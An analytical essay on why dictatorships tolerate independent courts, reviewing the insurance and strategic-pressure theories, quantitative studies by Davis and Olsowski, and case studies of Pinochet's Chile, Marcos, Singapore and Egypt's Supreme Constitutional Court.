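Ginsburg and Moustafa expect secure dictatorships to create courts that can rule against them. A regime that expects to last can wait for the growth and tax revenue that good courts bring, while one that may fall next year gains more by taking what it can now. Bureaucracies also grow and become harder to supervise as a regime ages. Old regimes also tend to run out of achievements to boast of. Gamal Abdel Nasser, who ruled Egypt until 1970, promised national independence, shared wealth and Arab unity. After much of this failed, his successor Sadat talked about the rule of law instead.

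The insurance theory, which Ginsburg named in earlier work on democracies, holds that a party that expects to lose the next election may want independent courts to stop its successors from persecuting it or reversing its policies. On this argument, Japan's judges had little independence because the Liberal Democratic Party, which held power for decades, did not expect to need their protection. Ginsburg and Moustafa doubt that the theory applies to dictatorships, because a party that loses power benefits only if the courts survive the change.

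Epperly (2019), in *The Political Foundations of Judicial Independence in Dictatorship and Democracy*, argues that political competition matters for judicial independence in every kind of regime, but far more in autocracies. The value of independent courts as insurance depends both on how likely a ruler is to lose power and on how much he would lose with it. Dictators have more at stake because they may be imprisoned or executed after losing power, while a defeated prime minister goes into opposition.

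Invented figures help show where the scholars disagree. Suppose that a ruler would lose 100 if he were punished after falling from power, and that an independent court would lower a fallen ruler's chance of punishment by 20 percentage points. To a ruler who expects to fall with probability p, the court is worth 20 × p. If tolerating the court means giving up power worth 5 today, he gains from it once p is above 0.25. Epperly's argument implies that the loss from punishment is larger. If it is 200, the ruler gains once p is above 0.125. Ginsburg and Moustafa would add the profits that the court brings while the ruler is in office. An extra 1 a year in tax revenue is worth about 20 to a ruler who expects twenty more years and only 2 to one who expects two. The 20-point reduction is open to dispute because it depends on whether the next government leaves the judges in place. Olsowski cites research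 suggesting that new governments usually do not replace independent courts, which would support the insurance theory.

Popova's *Judges and Politicians* argues that tolerating the court harms a ruler more as his danger of losing power grows, contrary to the assumption that the harm is constant. The book studies regimes between established democracy and established dictatorship, where elections matter but parties, newspapers and laws are weak. A few verdicts can decide an election there, because a court can ruin the one businessman who finances a rival party, close the party's only newspaper or strike its leader off the ballot. A ruler who is about to lose gains most from such verdicts, and he also starts to care about cases he would otherwise ignore, such as a commercial dispute involving an opposition donor. In the example above, if the court's harm to the ruler were 5 + 30 × p, it would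 exceed the benefit of 20 × p at every level of danger, and he would never accept the court as insurance.

Pressing judges is no harder for a weak ruler than for a strong one, because phone calls, withheld benefits and visits from the tax police don't require a majority in parliament. Strong rulers can accept losing in court because they have other tools. After winning the 2003 parliamentary elections, Vladimir Putin's government changed the registration rules instead of having to fight opposition parties case by case, and by the 2007 elections it had effectively destroyed two democratic parties. Rulers who want protection after leaving office can also find it without judges, for instance by collecting compromising material on their rivals. Popova calls this argument the theory of strategic pressure, and an earlier article, *Political Competition as an Obstacle to Judicial Independence in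 Electoral Democracies*, contains the same core argument.

Popova and the insurance theorists partly study different courts. Most insurance theorists study constitutional review by a country's highest judges, whose rulings bind future governments. Popova studies ordinary trials in lower courts, which settle current disputes and do little for anyone out of power. A ruler could therefore publicly strengthen the constitutional court while privately pressuring district judges. Popova also limits the theory to regimes between democracy and dictatorship, and leaves full dictatorships to scholars such as Ginsburg and Moustafa.

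Other evidence suggests that competition has no single effect. Aydın's *Judicial Independence across Democratic Regimes* examined 97 democracies and found that the effect of competition on judicial independence varied with the quality of the democracy. In *Political Competition and Judicial Independence*, Boston, Carlson and colleagues argue that competition can strengthen courts without anyone seeking insurance, because divided legislatures get little done and judges fill the gap. Research summarised by Moustafa found that governors in Russia's 89 regions set up constitutional courts only where power was concentrated, and not in regions with democratic competition or evenly balanced factions, where insurance should have been most attractive. The governors seem to have used these courts to entrench themselves against local rivals and Moscow.

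### Testing the insurance theory on 50 years of dictatorships

*The “Case” for Independent Courts* (Davis, 2024) tests the insurance theory on autocracies from 1960 to 2010. It opens with two rulers who gave judges more power. President Ernesto Zedillo of Mexico expanded the Supreme Court's powers of review in 1994, six years before his party lost the presidency after seven decades. President Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan gave up his veto over the Constitutional Council in 2017. Davis argues that such rulers strengthen courts to protect themselves from punishment, loss of their assets and political irrelevance.

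Researchers can't readily survey dictators about their fears, so Davis estimated the danger they faced with a Cox proportional hazards model, a method doctors use to study patients' survival. The model estimates how much a given factor raises the risk that an autocratic regime ends at a particular moment. Davis used the leader's age, a 0-to-10 index of civil unrest and war, and whether the country was in economic crisis. Across 2,528 country-years (one country in one year), each extra point on the index raised the risk of breakdown by about 11 per cent, and each extra ten years of the leader's age raised it by about 17 per cent. Economic crisis had no statistically significant effect.

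Davis then used the estimated risk in a second regression, on 2,212 country-years, to explain how independent the courts were. The measure of independence is an index by the political scientists Drew Linzer and Jeffrey Staton, who treated independence as not directly observable and inferred it from eight imperfect existing measures. The index runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that judges decide without outside influence and can expect officials to carry out their decisions.

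| What goes with judicial independence in Davis's regression | Change on the 0-to-1 index | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk of losing power | +0.015 | 0.006 |
| Age of the court | +0.021 | 0.001 |
| National income per person (log) | +0.037 | 0.003 |
| Single-party regime | +0.039 | 0.009 |
| Personalist regime | −0.026 | 0.010 |
| Military regime | +0.015 | 0.011 |
| Leader's time in office | +0.001 | 0.0003 |

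The estimate for risk is two and a half times its standard error, a measure of how far chance could have moved the estimate, so Davis concludes that leaders in greater danger are more likely to create or tolerate independent courts. The effect is small, though. If risk is measured relative to an average of 1, which seems the natural reading, going from complete peace to the worst unrest on the index would raise judicial independence by about 0.03, compared with a gap of 0.065 between single-party and personalist regimes.

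The first stage is the weakest part of the design. Its R², the share of variation that a model explains, is 0.006, which is tiny even though the maximum possible here was 0.371. Statistical tests do show that the three factors, age, unrest and crisis, together predict breakdown better than chance. Davis argues that the model should capture what a ruler sees and need not forecast breakdown well. But the weights on the factors come from breakdowns that actually happened, and a ruler's fear may depend far more on things the model leaves out, such as whether his generals are loyal. Davis also defines a crisis oddly, as any change in national income of more than 3 per cent, which would include a boom unless the intention was to count only falls.

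The model also estimates the danger to the regime, whereas the theory concerns the danger to the leader. A general whose colleagues are about to depose him may badly need insurance even when his regime is in no danger.

The uncertainty around the estimate of 0.015 is probably larger than 0.006, because Davis treats the estimated risk in the second regression as if it were known exactly and mentions no adjustment for this or for having many observations from the same country. Davis also does not mention fixed effects, which would compare each country only with itself in other years, so some of the result may reflect lasting differences between countries such as Mexico and Saudi Arabia.

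Even a solid correlation would not show why the courts were independent, because judges have their own reasons to change their behaviour when a regime weakens. Popova describes research by the political scientist Gretchen Helmke on Argentina's Supreme Court, whose judges began to rule against governments on their way out so that the next government would not punish them. The supreme courts of Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan sided with the opposition during the uprisings of 2003 to 2005, despite heavy pressure from the incumbents. Such rulings would raise a country's independence score when its ruler was in danger, even if the ruler had granted the judges nothing. Independent courts could also put a ruler in danger by giving opponents room to organise. To show that a ruler made courts independent as insurance, a researcher would need evidence of what he and his advisers discussed when they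 changed the law.

Two other results in the same regression fit the insurance theory poorly. Leaders who had been in office longer had slightly more independent courts, by 0.001 for each year, so fifteen more years went with as large an increase as one more unit of risk. This is closer to what Ginsburg and Moustafa would expect. However, long service does not guarantee a long future in office, and leaders who have served for decades are usually old, which raises their estimated risk. The result for personalist rulers is harder to reconcile with the theory. They face the worst treatment after a fall, so they should want insurance most, yet their courts are the least independent.

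The link between personalism and dependent courts may come partly from how judicial independence is measured. Olsowski objects that measures such as Linzer and Staton's mix the independence of judges with other aspects of the rule of law, including limits on the executive and even the financial assets held in banks. A regime counts as personalist because nobody can limit the leader, so it may score low on such a measure partly by definition.

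Olsowski's own study avoids several of these problems. He used fixed effects to analyze 112 autocracies between 1945 and 2010, and scored each one's personalism yearly on eight indicators, such as whether the leader controlled the security police or jailed officers without a fair trial. Experts' ratings of how often judges merely followed the government's wishes in cases important to it measured judicial independence, with separate ratings for the highest court and the lower courts. Independence fell as rule became more personal. In the lower courts, moving from low to high personalism went with a drop of about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 10. For the highest court, the effect disappeared once he took the lower courts into account.

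He suggests that personalist rulers want no rival power, value judgeships as rewards for supporters and, having removed their obvious competitors, may not plan for a time when neither they nor an ally is in charge. They may still treat the highest court slightly better than other courts, by about 0.2 points on the same scale, although this estimate is less certain. One possible reason is that foreign investors and donors are more likely to notice its rulings. Another is that it would make the final decision on a fallen leader's punishment. Olsowski's data fit both explanations, so they cannot show which one motivates these rulers.

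## Did Chile's Constitutional Tribunal constrain the junta that created it?

Chile's records come closer to showing what a ruler wanted and why he obeyed a judge than comparisons across a hundred dictatorships do. In 1985 the Constitutional Tribunal, whose seven members all owed their seats to the military regime, told the regime to change its rules for a plebiscite on General Augusto Pinochet's future. The government complied, as it did with later rulings on electoral law, and in October 1988 Pinochet lost the vote. Seventeen months later he handed the presidency to an elected civilian.

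### Four commanders with a veto each

On 11 September 1973 the commanders of Chile's army, navy, air force and national police overthrew Salvador Allende, the elected socialist president. They closed Congress and the three-year-old constitutional court, and by decree gave their junta all executive, legislative and constitution-making power. They had not settled how to divide this power among themselves, and Barros shows that the rules came out of conflicts in 1974 and 1975. Pinochet, the army commander, won the presidency, but the junta kept the power to make laws, and every law needed the consent of all its members.

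Barros traces this rule to the organisation of Chile's armed forces. The army, navy and air force had long been separate services, and no commander took orders from another. An army general in the presidency threatened the other services' independence, which they could protect by vetoing legislation. Barros reads the 1980 constitution as the compromise that ended their dispute with Pinochet over his attempts to hold both executive and legislative power. That would explain why it left the dictatorship's organisation unchanged, which many observers took as proof that the constitution's only purpose was to keep Pinochet in office.

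General Gustavo Leigh, the air force commander, used the veto most stubbornly, but it did not protect him. He called publicly for a timetable for the return to civilian rule, and in July 1978 the other three commanders removed him, declaring him unable to continue in his post. Verdugo (2021), in *How Judges Can Challenge Dictators and Get Away with It*, calls his departure a resignation and treats it as a sign that part of the regime took the promise of civilian rule seriously. Unlike the council members in the model by Li and colleagues, Leigh had no veto over his own expulsion. The air force kept its seat and its veto under a new commander, General Fernando Matthei, who had seen what could happen to a commander if the others united against him.

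Requiring unanimity also did not protect anyone outside the junta. In December 1974 the junta decreed that its earlier decrees counted as amendments to the 1925 constitution wherever they conflicted with it, so nobody could challenge them as unconstitutional. Barros found that before 1981 no institution could check the junta when its members agreed, although the Supreme Court still had the power to review laws and the comptroller general the power to review decrees.

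The ordinary courts kept their judges and gave the junta little trouble. The Supreme Court quickly recognised the new government. Between 1973 and 1983, Church lawyers filed about 5,400 habeas corpus petitions, which ask a judge to order the authorities to produce or release a prisoner. By the usual count, the courts granted ten. A truth commission later attributed close to 3,000 killings to the regime, including about 1,000 disappearances. Hilbink traces the judges' passivity to their training and the Supreme Court's control of promotions, which taught them that a good judge keeps out of politics.

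### A constitution with a deadline in it

The commanders had promised to restore order and return to barracks, but Pinochet often said that his government had goals and no deadlines. By the late 1970s some of the regime's supporters wanted a firmer legal basis for military rule. *The Constitution-Building Process in Chile* (Montes and Vial 2005) gives several reasons. The regime wanted to protect its free-market reforms from future left-wing governments, and force alone would not make it legitimate for long. It also faced foreign pressure after its agents murdered Orlando Letelier, a former minister under Allende, with a car bomb in Washington.

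A commission of lawyers under Enrique Ortúzar drafted the constitution in private from 1973 to 1978. An advisory Council of State revised it, and the junta then spent a month changing it in secret. One version would have made Pinochet president for sixteen years. His advisers warned that this would look like a broken promise, so he accepted an eight-year term, followed by a plebiscite on the next eight. On 11 September 1980 the government reported that 67 per cent of voters had approved the constitution. There was no electoral roll, the government had appointed everyone who counted the votes, and all political parties were illegal.

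The constitution had a permanent text, which would apply in full once civilians returned to power, and transitional clauses for the years until then. Under those clauses, the commanders of the army, navy, air force and police would unanimously name a single presidential candidate in 1988, and voters would accept or reject him. If they rejected him, Pinochet would stay in office for one more year while the country held competitive elections.

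The permanent text also created the Constitutional Tribunal, which began work in March 1981. The tribunal had to review every "organic constitutional law" before the law took effect, even if no one had complained. These laws filled in the constitution on listed subjects, such as elections and political parties. Verdugo thinks the regime wanted the tribunal to make the junta's laws look lawful, settle legal disputes among the commanders, ban hostile parties and, above all, defend the constitution against future elected congresses.

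The regime had good reason to expect the tribunal to obey. The Supreme Court chose three of the seven judges from among its own members, the National Security Council chose two, and Pinochet and the junta chose one each. Pinochet chaired the council, and the junta's members sat on it. Most judges had eight-year terms that the regime could renew or let lapse before any elected congress met. Because the tribunal published dissents, the government knew how each judge had voted. The work was part-time, so some judges could also advise the junta or hold other posts that the junta could take away.

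For four years the tribunal, as expected, did not constrain the junta. It reviewed 24 bills between 1981 and 1985 and found nothing unconstitutional in any of them, according to *Jurisprudencia del Tribunal Constitucional (1981-1991)* (Zapata Larraín 1991). In January 1985 it also declared the Communist Party, a wing of the Socialist Party and two other left-wing groups unconstitutional. But between 1985 and 1989 it found parts of the junta's bills unconstitutional nine times.

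The terms of three judges had ended early in 1985. Zapata Larraín's tally of 17 split decisions between 1981 and 1989 shows how the new tribunal tended to divide. Ortúzar, who had led the drafting of the constitution, relied on its literal words and the drafters' intent, while Eugenio Valenzuela read each clause in light of its purpose and the constitution as a whole.

| Judge, 1985–89 | Appointed by | Usual side in split votes |
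|---|---|---|
| Eugenio Valenzuela | National Security Council | Valenzuela |
| Julio Philippi | Junta | Valenzuela |
| Luis Maldonado | Supreme Court | Valenzuela |
| José María Eyzaguirre | Supreme Court | Between the two, more often Valenzuela |
| Enrique Ortúzar | National Security Council | Ortúzar |
| Marcos Aburto | Supreme Court | Ortúzar |
| Eduardo Urzúa | Pinochet | Ortúzar |

Urzúa, whom Pinochet had chosen, agreed with Ortúzar in every split decision. The decisive votes came from judges appointed by other bodies. In the party case, four judges had outvoted Valenzuela, Philippi and Eyzaguirre on the preliminary question of whether the tribunal could ban parties that the junta had already dissolved in 1973. Maldonado then replaced one of those four, which gave the minority a fourth vote. There is no sign that the Supreme Court intended this, since it had been loyal to the regime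 throughout. Zapata Larraín warns against overstating the division between the two camps, because the judges were independent-minded and each case had its own circumstances. Still, if Pinochet had filled all three vacancies with men like Urzúa, Valenzuela would probably have lost.

### Case 33 and the rulings that followed

Case 33 concerned a bill on the electoral court, which would check vote counts, hear complaints and declare results. Under the bill, this court would start work at the first election for Congress, after the plebiscite. The junta had a strong legal argument, because the eleventh transitional clause of the constitution, which Chileans had supposedly approved in 1980, set the same starting date if read literally.

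On 24 September 1985 the tribunal decided that the electoral court had to exist before the plebiscite. Valenzuela wrote the reasoning, which began with article 18 of the permanent text and its requirement of a public electoral system. The judges held that review by an electoral court was an "essential and vital" part of any vote and that a plebiscite could hardly be legitimate without it. They called the coming plebiscite the most important political act of the transition, because in it the people would exercise sovereignty and begin the period in which the whole permanent constitution applied. They argued that it made no sense to apply the constitution's guarantees to a congressional election and withhold them from this vote, and concluded that the transitional clause had to give way. In *Seis sentencias relevantes del Tribunal Constitucional de Chile sobre derechos políticos* (2022), Fernández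 González, who sits on the present-day tribunal, treats the decision as a model of reading a constitution as a system.

The majority said judges should avoid any reading that leaves a clause without effect, yet their own reading left the transitional clause with little effect. Verdugo concedes the junta could plausibly claim to have carried out the constitution as written. But the judges had based their decision on the regime's own text and on an institution the regime had planned. Some of the regime's legal advisers welcomed the ruling because a victory in a supervised vote would be worth more to Pinochet. The junta changed the bill and published the law on 15 November, less than two months after the ruling.

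In September 1986, in case 38, the tribunal struck down twelve provisions of the voter registration bill and reduced the electoral director's freedom to cancel registrations. A proper roll was important because an earlier referendum had been held without one. By the end of June 1988, about six and a half million people had registered.

In Case 43, decided on 24 February 1987, the tribunal let the junta require political parties to have a minimum number of members, which the opposition might have seen as an obstacle. But it removed a ban on funding by associations, a temporary ban on new parties advertising their programmes, and seven rules that interfered with how parties ran themselves. It also denied the electoral director the power to reject a new party by deciding for himself that its papers had been deliberately falsified. The judges defined for the first time when a law destroys the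 essence of a right. They held that a law does this if it takes away what makes the right recognisable, or if it makes the right impossible to exercise, hinders it unreasonably or leaves it without legal protection. The definition bound the junta on the details of party law, but the left-wing parties that the tribunal had banned two years earlier remained illegal.

In case 53, on 5 April 1988, the tribunal struck down six provisions of the bill on voting and counting, including some that treated independents worse than party members, who could supervise the voting and the count. It also made the junta state when the plebiscite would take place and when presidential elections would follow if Pinochet lost. The bill had allowed a range of dates, which made it hard for the opposition to plan.

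Lawyers disagree about how far the tribunal went on equal access to the media. Fernández González writes that the judges did not declare the bill unconstitutional on this point but urged the junta to complete it with rules for fair campaigning in the press, on radio and on television. Writing a few months before the vote, the constitutional lawyer Cea Egaña (*Marco jurídico-político del plebiscito de 1988*, 1988) treated the same passage as an order and thought the plebiscite could not lawfully take place until the junta obeyed it. The junta did add the rules. The tribunal later rejected a television channel's objection to carrying campaign broadcasts. The government aired the broadcasts at an hour when few people usually watched, but commentators have since called the opposition's access to television the deciding factor in the result.

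### Why the commanders obeyed

Verdugo argues, much as theories of credible commitment would, that the junta obeyed the tribunal because defiance would have harmed the junta's own interests. He adds that judges can make defiance more harmful to a ruler by basing a decision on something the ruler needs to protect. He calls this a constitutional paradox, because the ruler must either accept the defeat or damage his own institution.

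The commanders needed to protect the constitution because it held together a coalition that ranged from hard-liners to conservatives who expected a real return to elections. It also promised the armed forces safeguards after they left office, including appointed senators, commanders whom a president could not easily dismiss, and large majorities required to change laws such as the amnesty. Without such safeguards, Chilean officers might face trial, as officers had in neighbouring Argentina. If the junta had overridden the tribunal on the plebiscite, it would have taught its successors that they could override the constitution too. Verdugo finds that the junta did not ignore the rulings, threaten the judges, deny their jurisdiction, or ask the Supreme Court or the comptroller general for a contrary opinion.

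Verdugo adds that Pinochet expected to win. Polls by Gallup and others kept predicting his victory, and he distrusted the opposition's polls, including one from June 1988 that had him losing by 41 per cent to 37. He therefore probably saw little risk in holding a fair vote. Verdugo thinks the regime would have had much more reason to defy the tribunal if the coalition had been united or if Pinochet had been less confident of winning.

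Verdugo infers how damaging defiance would have been partly from the fact that the regime complied, so compliance cannot also be evidence for that damage. His independent evidence is that the regime was divided. Moderate supporters and opponents of the regime proposed a different transition, which Matthei publicly called "interesting". Matthei also suggested that Pinochet leave the army and run as a civilian, while Admiral José Merino, the navy commander, favoured a civilian candidate. These divisions make it plausible that defiance would have split the junta. The commanders' discussions of each ruling as it arrived would be better evidence, and the minutes of their sessions survive, but Verdugo cites no such discussion.

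Montes and Vial put more weight on pressure from abroad. Chile's economy depended on foreign trade, finance and investment, so Pinochet was vulnerable to sanctions, and by the mid-1980s the United States openly favoured his departure and helped to fund the campaign against him. This pressure could explain why the regime held a credible vote, but it explains less well why the regime gave way on technical points such as the starting date of the electoral court, which few foreign governments were likely to notice.

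The tribunal's rulings count as constraint because the junta gave up a bill it would rather have kept. The commanders had agreed on a version that would have left the plebiscite without judicial supervision. Valenzuela later said that Hugo Rosende, the justice minister, had wanted the 1988 vote to be like the one in 1980 and thought that he could manipulate the tribunal. But Pinochet expected to win, so he probably thought at the time that obeying would do him little harm. The regime also punished Valenzuela, though late and mildly, when the National Security Council replaced him at the end of his term.

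Bolivia under Evo Morales shows how much the Chilean tribunal's influence depended on the junta's attachment to its own constitution. Morales's supporters dismantled Bolivia's constitutional tribunal before voters approved a new constitution in 2009. Verdugo points out that the Bolivian judges belonged to the order Morales was trying to replace, so attacking them damaged nothing he wanted to keep.

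### The night of 5 October 1988

In a speech in August 1987, more than a year before the plebiscite, Pinochet hinted that he might not be bound by the result. He called the vote a consultation and said that it was not an election, whatever the opposition claimed. Merino quickly explained that Pinochet had only meant that voters would approve or reject the candidate. Cea Egaña considered a merely advisory vote unconstitutional and worried that supporters of the idea were preparing for defeat.

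Pinochet lost on 5 October, when 55 per cent voted No and 43 per cent voted Yes. The government's first bulletins that evening put him ahead, then slowed. The opposition had observers at the polling tables, and its own computer count showed him losing. On his way into the presidential palace after midnight, Matthei told reporters that the No seemed to have won. Matthei later said that he refused when Pinochet asked the commanders inside to sign a document giving him emergency powers, and that neither Merino nor General Rodolfo Stange of the police took Pinochet's side. This account flatters Matthei, but he did make his remark to the reporters a few hours before the government admitted defeat.

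On the evening of 6 October, Pinochet appeared on television in uniform after a month of wearing civilian suits. He told viewers that they had voted only on who would lead the country, and that the constitution and its timetable were not in question. "Military Dictatorship and Constitutionalism in Chile", the last chapter of Barros (2002), describes the speech as an indirect reminder that the constitution gave Pinochet and the junta another year in power. Parties on the left demanded his immediate resignation and others wanted early elections, but he stayed until March 1990, as the transitional clauses allowed.

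The tribunal's rulings had changed how much everyone knew about the result, though the tribunal had no part in the decisions of that night and its rulings could not have made Matthei refuse. In 1980 nobody could have shown that the government had invented votes, because there was no roll to compare them with. In 1988 there was a roll, legal parties had watched the count, and an electoral court was ready to certify the result. A commander who wanted to respect the vote could point to a figure that both sides could check, and one who wanted to annul it would have had to do so in public. The rulings deserve only part of the credit, because the opposition's own count also contributed much to this.

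### One man or four?

The older view of Chile as a one-man dictatorship had good reasons behind it. Genaro Arriagada, whose analysis in the 1980s shaped this view, showed how Pinochet used the rules on promotion and retirement to rid the army of potential rivals. Pinochet was president for almost all of military rule, commanded the army throughout, and helped remove Leigh. In 1988 he became the junta's candidate even though Merino had wanted a civilian and Matthei had wanted him out of uniform. The navy's power to veto bills made no difference to opponents held in secret prisons.

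*Personalization and Institutional Constraints* (Barros, 2001) argues that Pinochet never gained the supremacy that others credited him with. Verdugo accepts much of this but thinks Barros probably goes too far in likening the limits on Pinochet to constitutionalism, meaning government under law. The two views of Pinochet's power are more compatible than the dispute suggests, because he dominated the army and the day-to-day government while the other commanders could refuse to sign laws. He needed their signatures on the night of the plebiscite, which shows that he did not rule alone.

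Barros concludes from this that pluralism within the ruling bloc is the basic condition for institutions to limit a dictatorship. The years before 1981 show that pluralism is not enough by itself, because the same four services shared power then and nothing stopped them when they agreed. Argentina's army, navy and air force also shared power after 1976, and no court held them to a constitution. Chile's junta was in a different position once it had a written timetable and a body that had to review its laws, and could no longer amend the constitution on its own.

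Case 33 is a harder test of his conclusion than it first appears. The junta legislated by unanimity, so every commander had consented to the bill that the tribunal rejected. The judges therefore overruled the junta as a whole on a core interest, the succession, rather than siding with one commander against another. But Merino and Matthei could accept a fair vote more easily than Pinochet could. The rulings on elections also left in place the transitional clauses that let the executive detain people without trial and send them into exile. If all four commanders had been determined to keep Pinochet in power by any means, seven part-time judges could probably have done little to stop them.

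## How do rulers keep independent courts away from what matters most?

Most rulers who tolerate independent judges keep them away from subjects such as elections, and seldom need to attack them directly to do so. Ginsburg and Moustafa describe four less direct methods: giving judges reasons to restrain themselves, sending sensitive cases to separate courts, limiting who can bring a case and where, and weakening the lawyers and activists on whom courts depend. Chile's junta was an exception. It required its tribunal to review every law on elections, which gave seven judges a say in how Pinochet could lose office.

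### Four methods of containment

Judges restrain themselves partly because they can foresee how a ruler will react. A judge who wants reform needs the trust of the activists who bring cases, but a ruling against one of the ruler's core interests may achieve nothing and may end his chance to help people in lesser cases. He therefore tends to challenge the regime on lesser matters and goes further only when it looks likely to fall.

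Rulers can reinforce this caution with rewards. Aziz's *Independence Without Accountability* describes how this worked among Egypt's ordinary judges. A 1972 law gave the president and the justice ministry influence over senior appointments, transfers, promotions and secondments, which are temporary and often lucrative posts in other state bodies. A judge who offended the government might be transferred to a remote rural courthouse, or the judiciary might reject his son's application to join it. Aziz argues that when judges campaigned for independence, they mostly wanted to hand out these benefits themselves.

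Rulers send the cases they care about most to separate courts, where judges have no tenure, defendants have fewer rights, and the ruler can often order a retrial if he dislikes the verdict. Mussolini's Italy had a special tribunal for the defence of the state, and Salazar's Portugal had plenary tribunals. In Nazi Germany, ordinary judges kept deciding business and family disputes but gave up cases to exceptional courts whenever the regime required it. Rulers can also control important cases without separate courts. Moustafa cites research on Russia, where officials telephone judges in the rare cases that matter to them and leave the same judges alone in the rest.

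Limits on access reduce the number of people who can raise a constitutional question and the number of judges who can answer it. Nasser took the power to review laws away from Egypt's ordinary judges and gave it to a single court, because a few known judges are easier to bargain with than hundreds. Turkey's 1961 constitution let ordinary courts decide a constitutional question themselves if the Constitutional Court took too long, but the country's generals removed this power in the 1982 constitution. Rules on standing, which define who is affected closely enough to sue, can exclude many of the remaining cases.

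The fourth method targets the people who bring cases, since judges can only decide the cases brought to them. The political scientist Charles Epp found that in democracies rights expanded most where advocates had the money and organisation to bring one case after another. Dictatorships can use laws on associations to prevent such repeated litigation. A group that loses its legal status must disband and start again under another name, and rarely gets as far as a planned series of lawsuits.

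These methods reduce what a ruler loses by tolerating independent judges. Suppose, with invented figures, that independent judges attract investment worth 10 a year to him and rule against him in one case out of five. The commercial and administrative cases are together worth 10 to him, and the security trials 100. If the judges hear everything, he can expect to lose a fifth of 110, or 22. That is more than the 10 he gains, so he would do better with obedient judges. If a military court takes the security trials, he can expect to lose only 2, which leaves him 8 better off with independent judges.

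Ginsburg and Moustafa therefore expect the dictatorships with the most independent courts to also have the most elaborate systems of special courts. They base this on case studies and do not test it by measuring courts across many countries. A ruler leaves political cases with ordinary judges while they defer to him and moves the cases to special courts when they resist. He may also stop using courts altogether, as Argentina's generals did.

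### Spain, the Philippines and Singapore

Franco used special tribunals to keep most cases that could hurt him away from his ordinary judges. Toharia, who studied those judges while Franco was in power, observed that leaving them alone let the regime claim, at home and abroad, to have an independent justice system and to be subject to the rule of law. The claim was partly true, but the Spanish courts did not constrain the regime.

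Marcos relied more on his judges' caution. Under martial law he did not close the Supreme Court or dismiss its justices. In 1973 they heard a challenge to his new constitution, which he had proclaimed ratified after citizens' assemblies voted for it, largely by a show of hands. Six of the ten justices thought the ratification had not followed the law, but the court dismissed the challenge and let the constitution stand. This was the case in which two justices wrote that only a stronger force could prevail. The court also accepted decrees that reduced its jurisdiction. The legal scholar Rolando del Carmen predicted in 1973 that Marcos would not destroy the court, because it had so far done him more good than harm. A count of dismissed judges would show very little interference, even though the court gave way on Marcos's core interests for fourteen years.

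In Singapore the ruling party let the judges rule against it and then changed the law. In December 1988 the Court of Appeal ordered the release of four people held without trial under the Internal Security Act, and said that judges could examine whether the government had adequate grounds for such detentions. The police released the four and legally rearrested them within minutes. In January 1989 parliament amended the constitution and the Act to restrict this kind of review.

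### Egypt's Supreme Constitutional Court

Egypt's rulers had already tried governing without independent courts. In the 1950s Nasser's supporters beat the president of the administrative courts, Abd al-Raziq al-Sanhuri, and forced him to resign, and the government then retired or transferred twenty prominent judges. It also nationalised much of the private sector. *The Struggle for Constitutional Power* (Moustafa, 2007) reports that Egyptians sent about $2 billion a year abroad, roughly three and a half times the investment from all domestic sources.

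For most of the 1970s, Sadat tried and failed to bring this money back with promises alone. Investors had no reason to think that he wouldn't seize their property too. In 1979 his government established the Supreme Constitutional Court to reassure them. The court could strike down laws and had a large say in choosing its own members. The president filled each vacancy from two candidates, one nominated by the court's justices and the other by the chief justice. He chose the chief justice himself, but for two decades the post went by custom to the court's most senior member.

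The judges soon ruled on matters of more concern to politicians than to investors. In April 1987 they struck down a law that barred certain people from political life, rejecting the government's argument that the law was beyond review because voters had approved it in a referendum. Egypt Justice's *Political Isolation/Participation Laws* records that the ruling let hundreds of banned figures return to politics, including the leaders of the Wafd, the main liberal party before the 1952 coup.

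In Egypt's 1984 election, candidates could stand for parliament only on a party's list, which excluded independents. Mubarak, who had succeeded Sadat in 1981, expected the constitutional court to reject this rule. He changed the law, dissolved parliament and held new elections before the judges ruled against the old law in May 1987. This is a rare documented case of the deterrence that scholars attribute to constitutional courts.

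The new law reserved only 48 of the 448 elected seats for independents, and the ruling National Democratic Party won 348. In 1990 the court found this law unconstitutional too. The government argued that an article of the constitution allowed a mixed system. The judges read the constitution as a whole and held that the law favoured party candidates too heavily over individuals. They also held, according to Egypt Justice's *SCC on Election Laws*, that freedom of opinion meant nobody should have to join a government-approved party to stand for election. Mubarak dissolved parliament again.

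Mubarak had a choice, as the fate of another court's rulings on the same parliament shows. The Supreme Administrative Court annulled the results for 78 seats because of fraud by the ruling party. Egypt Justice's *Election Laws* reports that parliament recognised seven of these rulings and ignored the rest. Its members had a legal excuse, because the constitution let them judge the validity of their own elections. They also had a strong motive. If all 78 seats had belonged to the ruling party, losing them would have left it with 270, short of the two-thirds majority it needed to nominate the president. Holding a new election under a new law was less dangerous. The party won the next one easily, and most of the main opposition parties boycotted it. The 1990 ruling constrained Mubarak, who lost a parliament he wanted to keep, but it did not threaten his hold on power.

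The judges held back where the risk was greater. They upheld the Emergency State Security Courts, which tried political cases with fewer safeguards, and put off ruling on whether the president could send civilians before military courts. Since Egypt was under a permanent state of emergency, these courts amounted to a second legal system. Moustafa calls the result "bounded activism". He thinks the judges avoided a confrontation they would have lost, and that Mubarak tolerated their other rulings because he could always send his opponents to these other courts. Activists challenged the emergency courts anyway because they wanted the publicity, though they expected to lose.

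In the 1990s human rights groups turned to the court in a more organised way. An extract from Moustafa's book in Jadaliyya, an online magazine about the Middle East, follows one of them, the Center for Human Rights Legal Aid. From late 1997 its lawyers set out to overturn the law on trade union elections. Only another judge could refer the question to the court, so they filed fifty cases in the lower courts. Ten reached the court, and within months it struck down part of the law. Some lower-court judges announced in opposition newspapers that they would refer certain laws at once if anyone challenged them. But the groups were easy targets. The Egyptian Organization for Human Rights spent more than a decade in litigation over its right to exist, and the government took control of the lawyers' professional association.

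In 2000 Egypt's Supreme Constitutional Court struck down a restrictive law on private associations. That July it ruled that judges, rather than government employees, had to supervise voting at every polling station, a reading of the constitution that parliament had resisted for years. The government complied, and that autumn's election was harder to rig inside the polling stations, though police kept many opposition voters from reaching them. In 2005, with judges still supervising, candidates from the banned Islamist movement, the Muslim Brotherhood, won 88 seats, far more than before.

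By then Mubarak had reined in the court. In 2001 he ignored the custom of promoting its most senior member and appointed Fathi Naguib, a senior justice ministry official, as chief justice. The appointment required no new law, because the statute had let the president choose the chief justice since 1979. Naguib brought in compliant judges. In 2002 parliament passed another restrictive law on associations, and in 2007 it amended the constitution so that a judge no longer supervised each ballot box.

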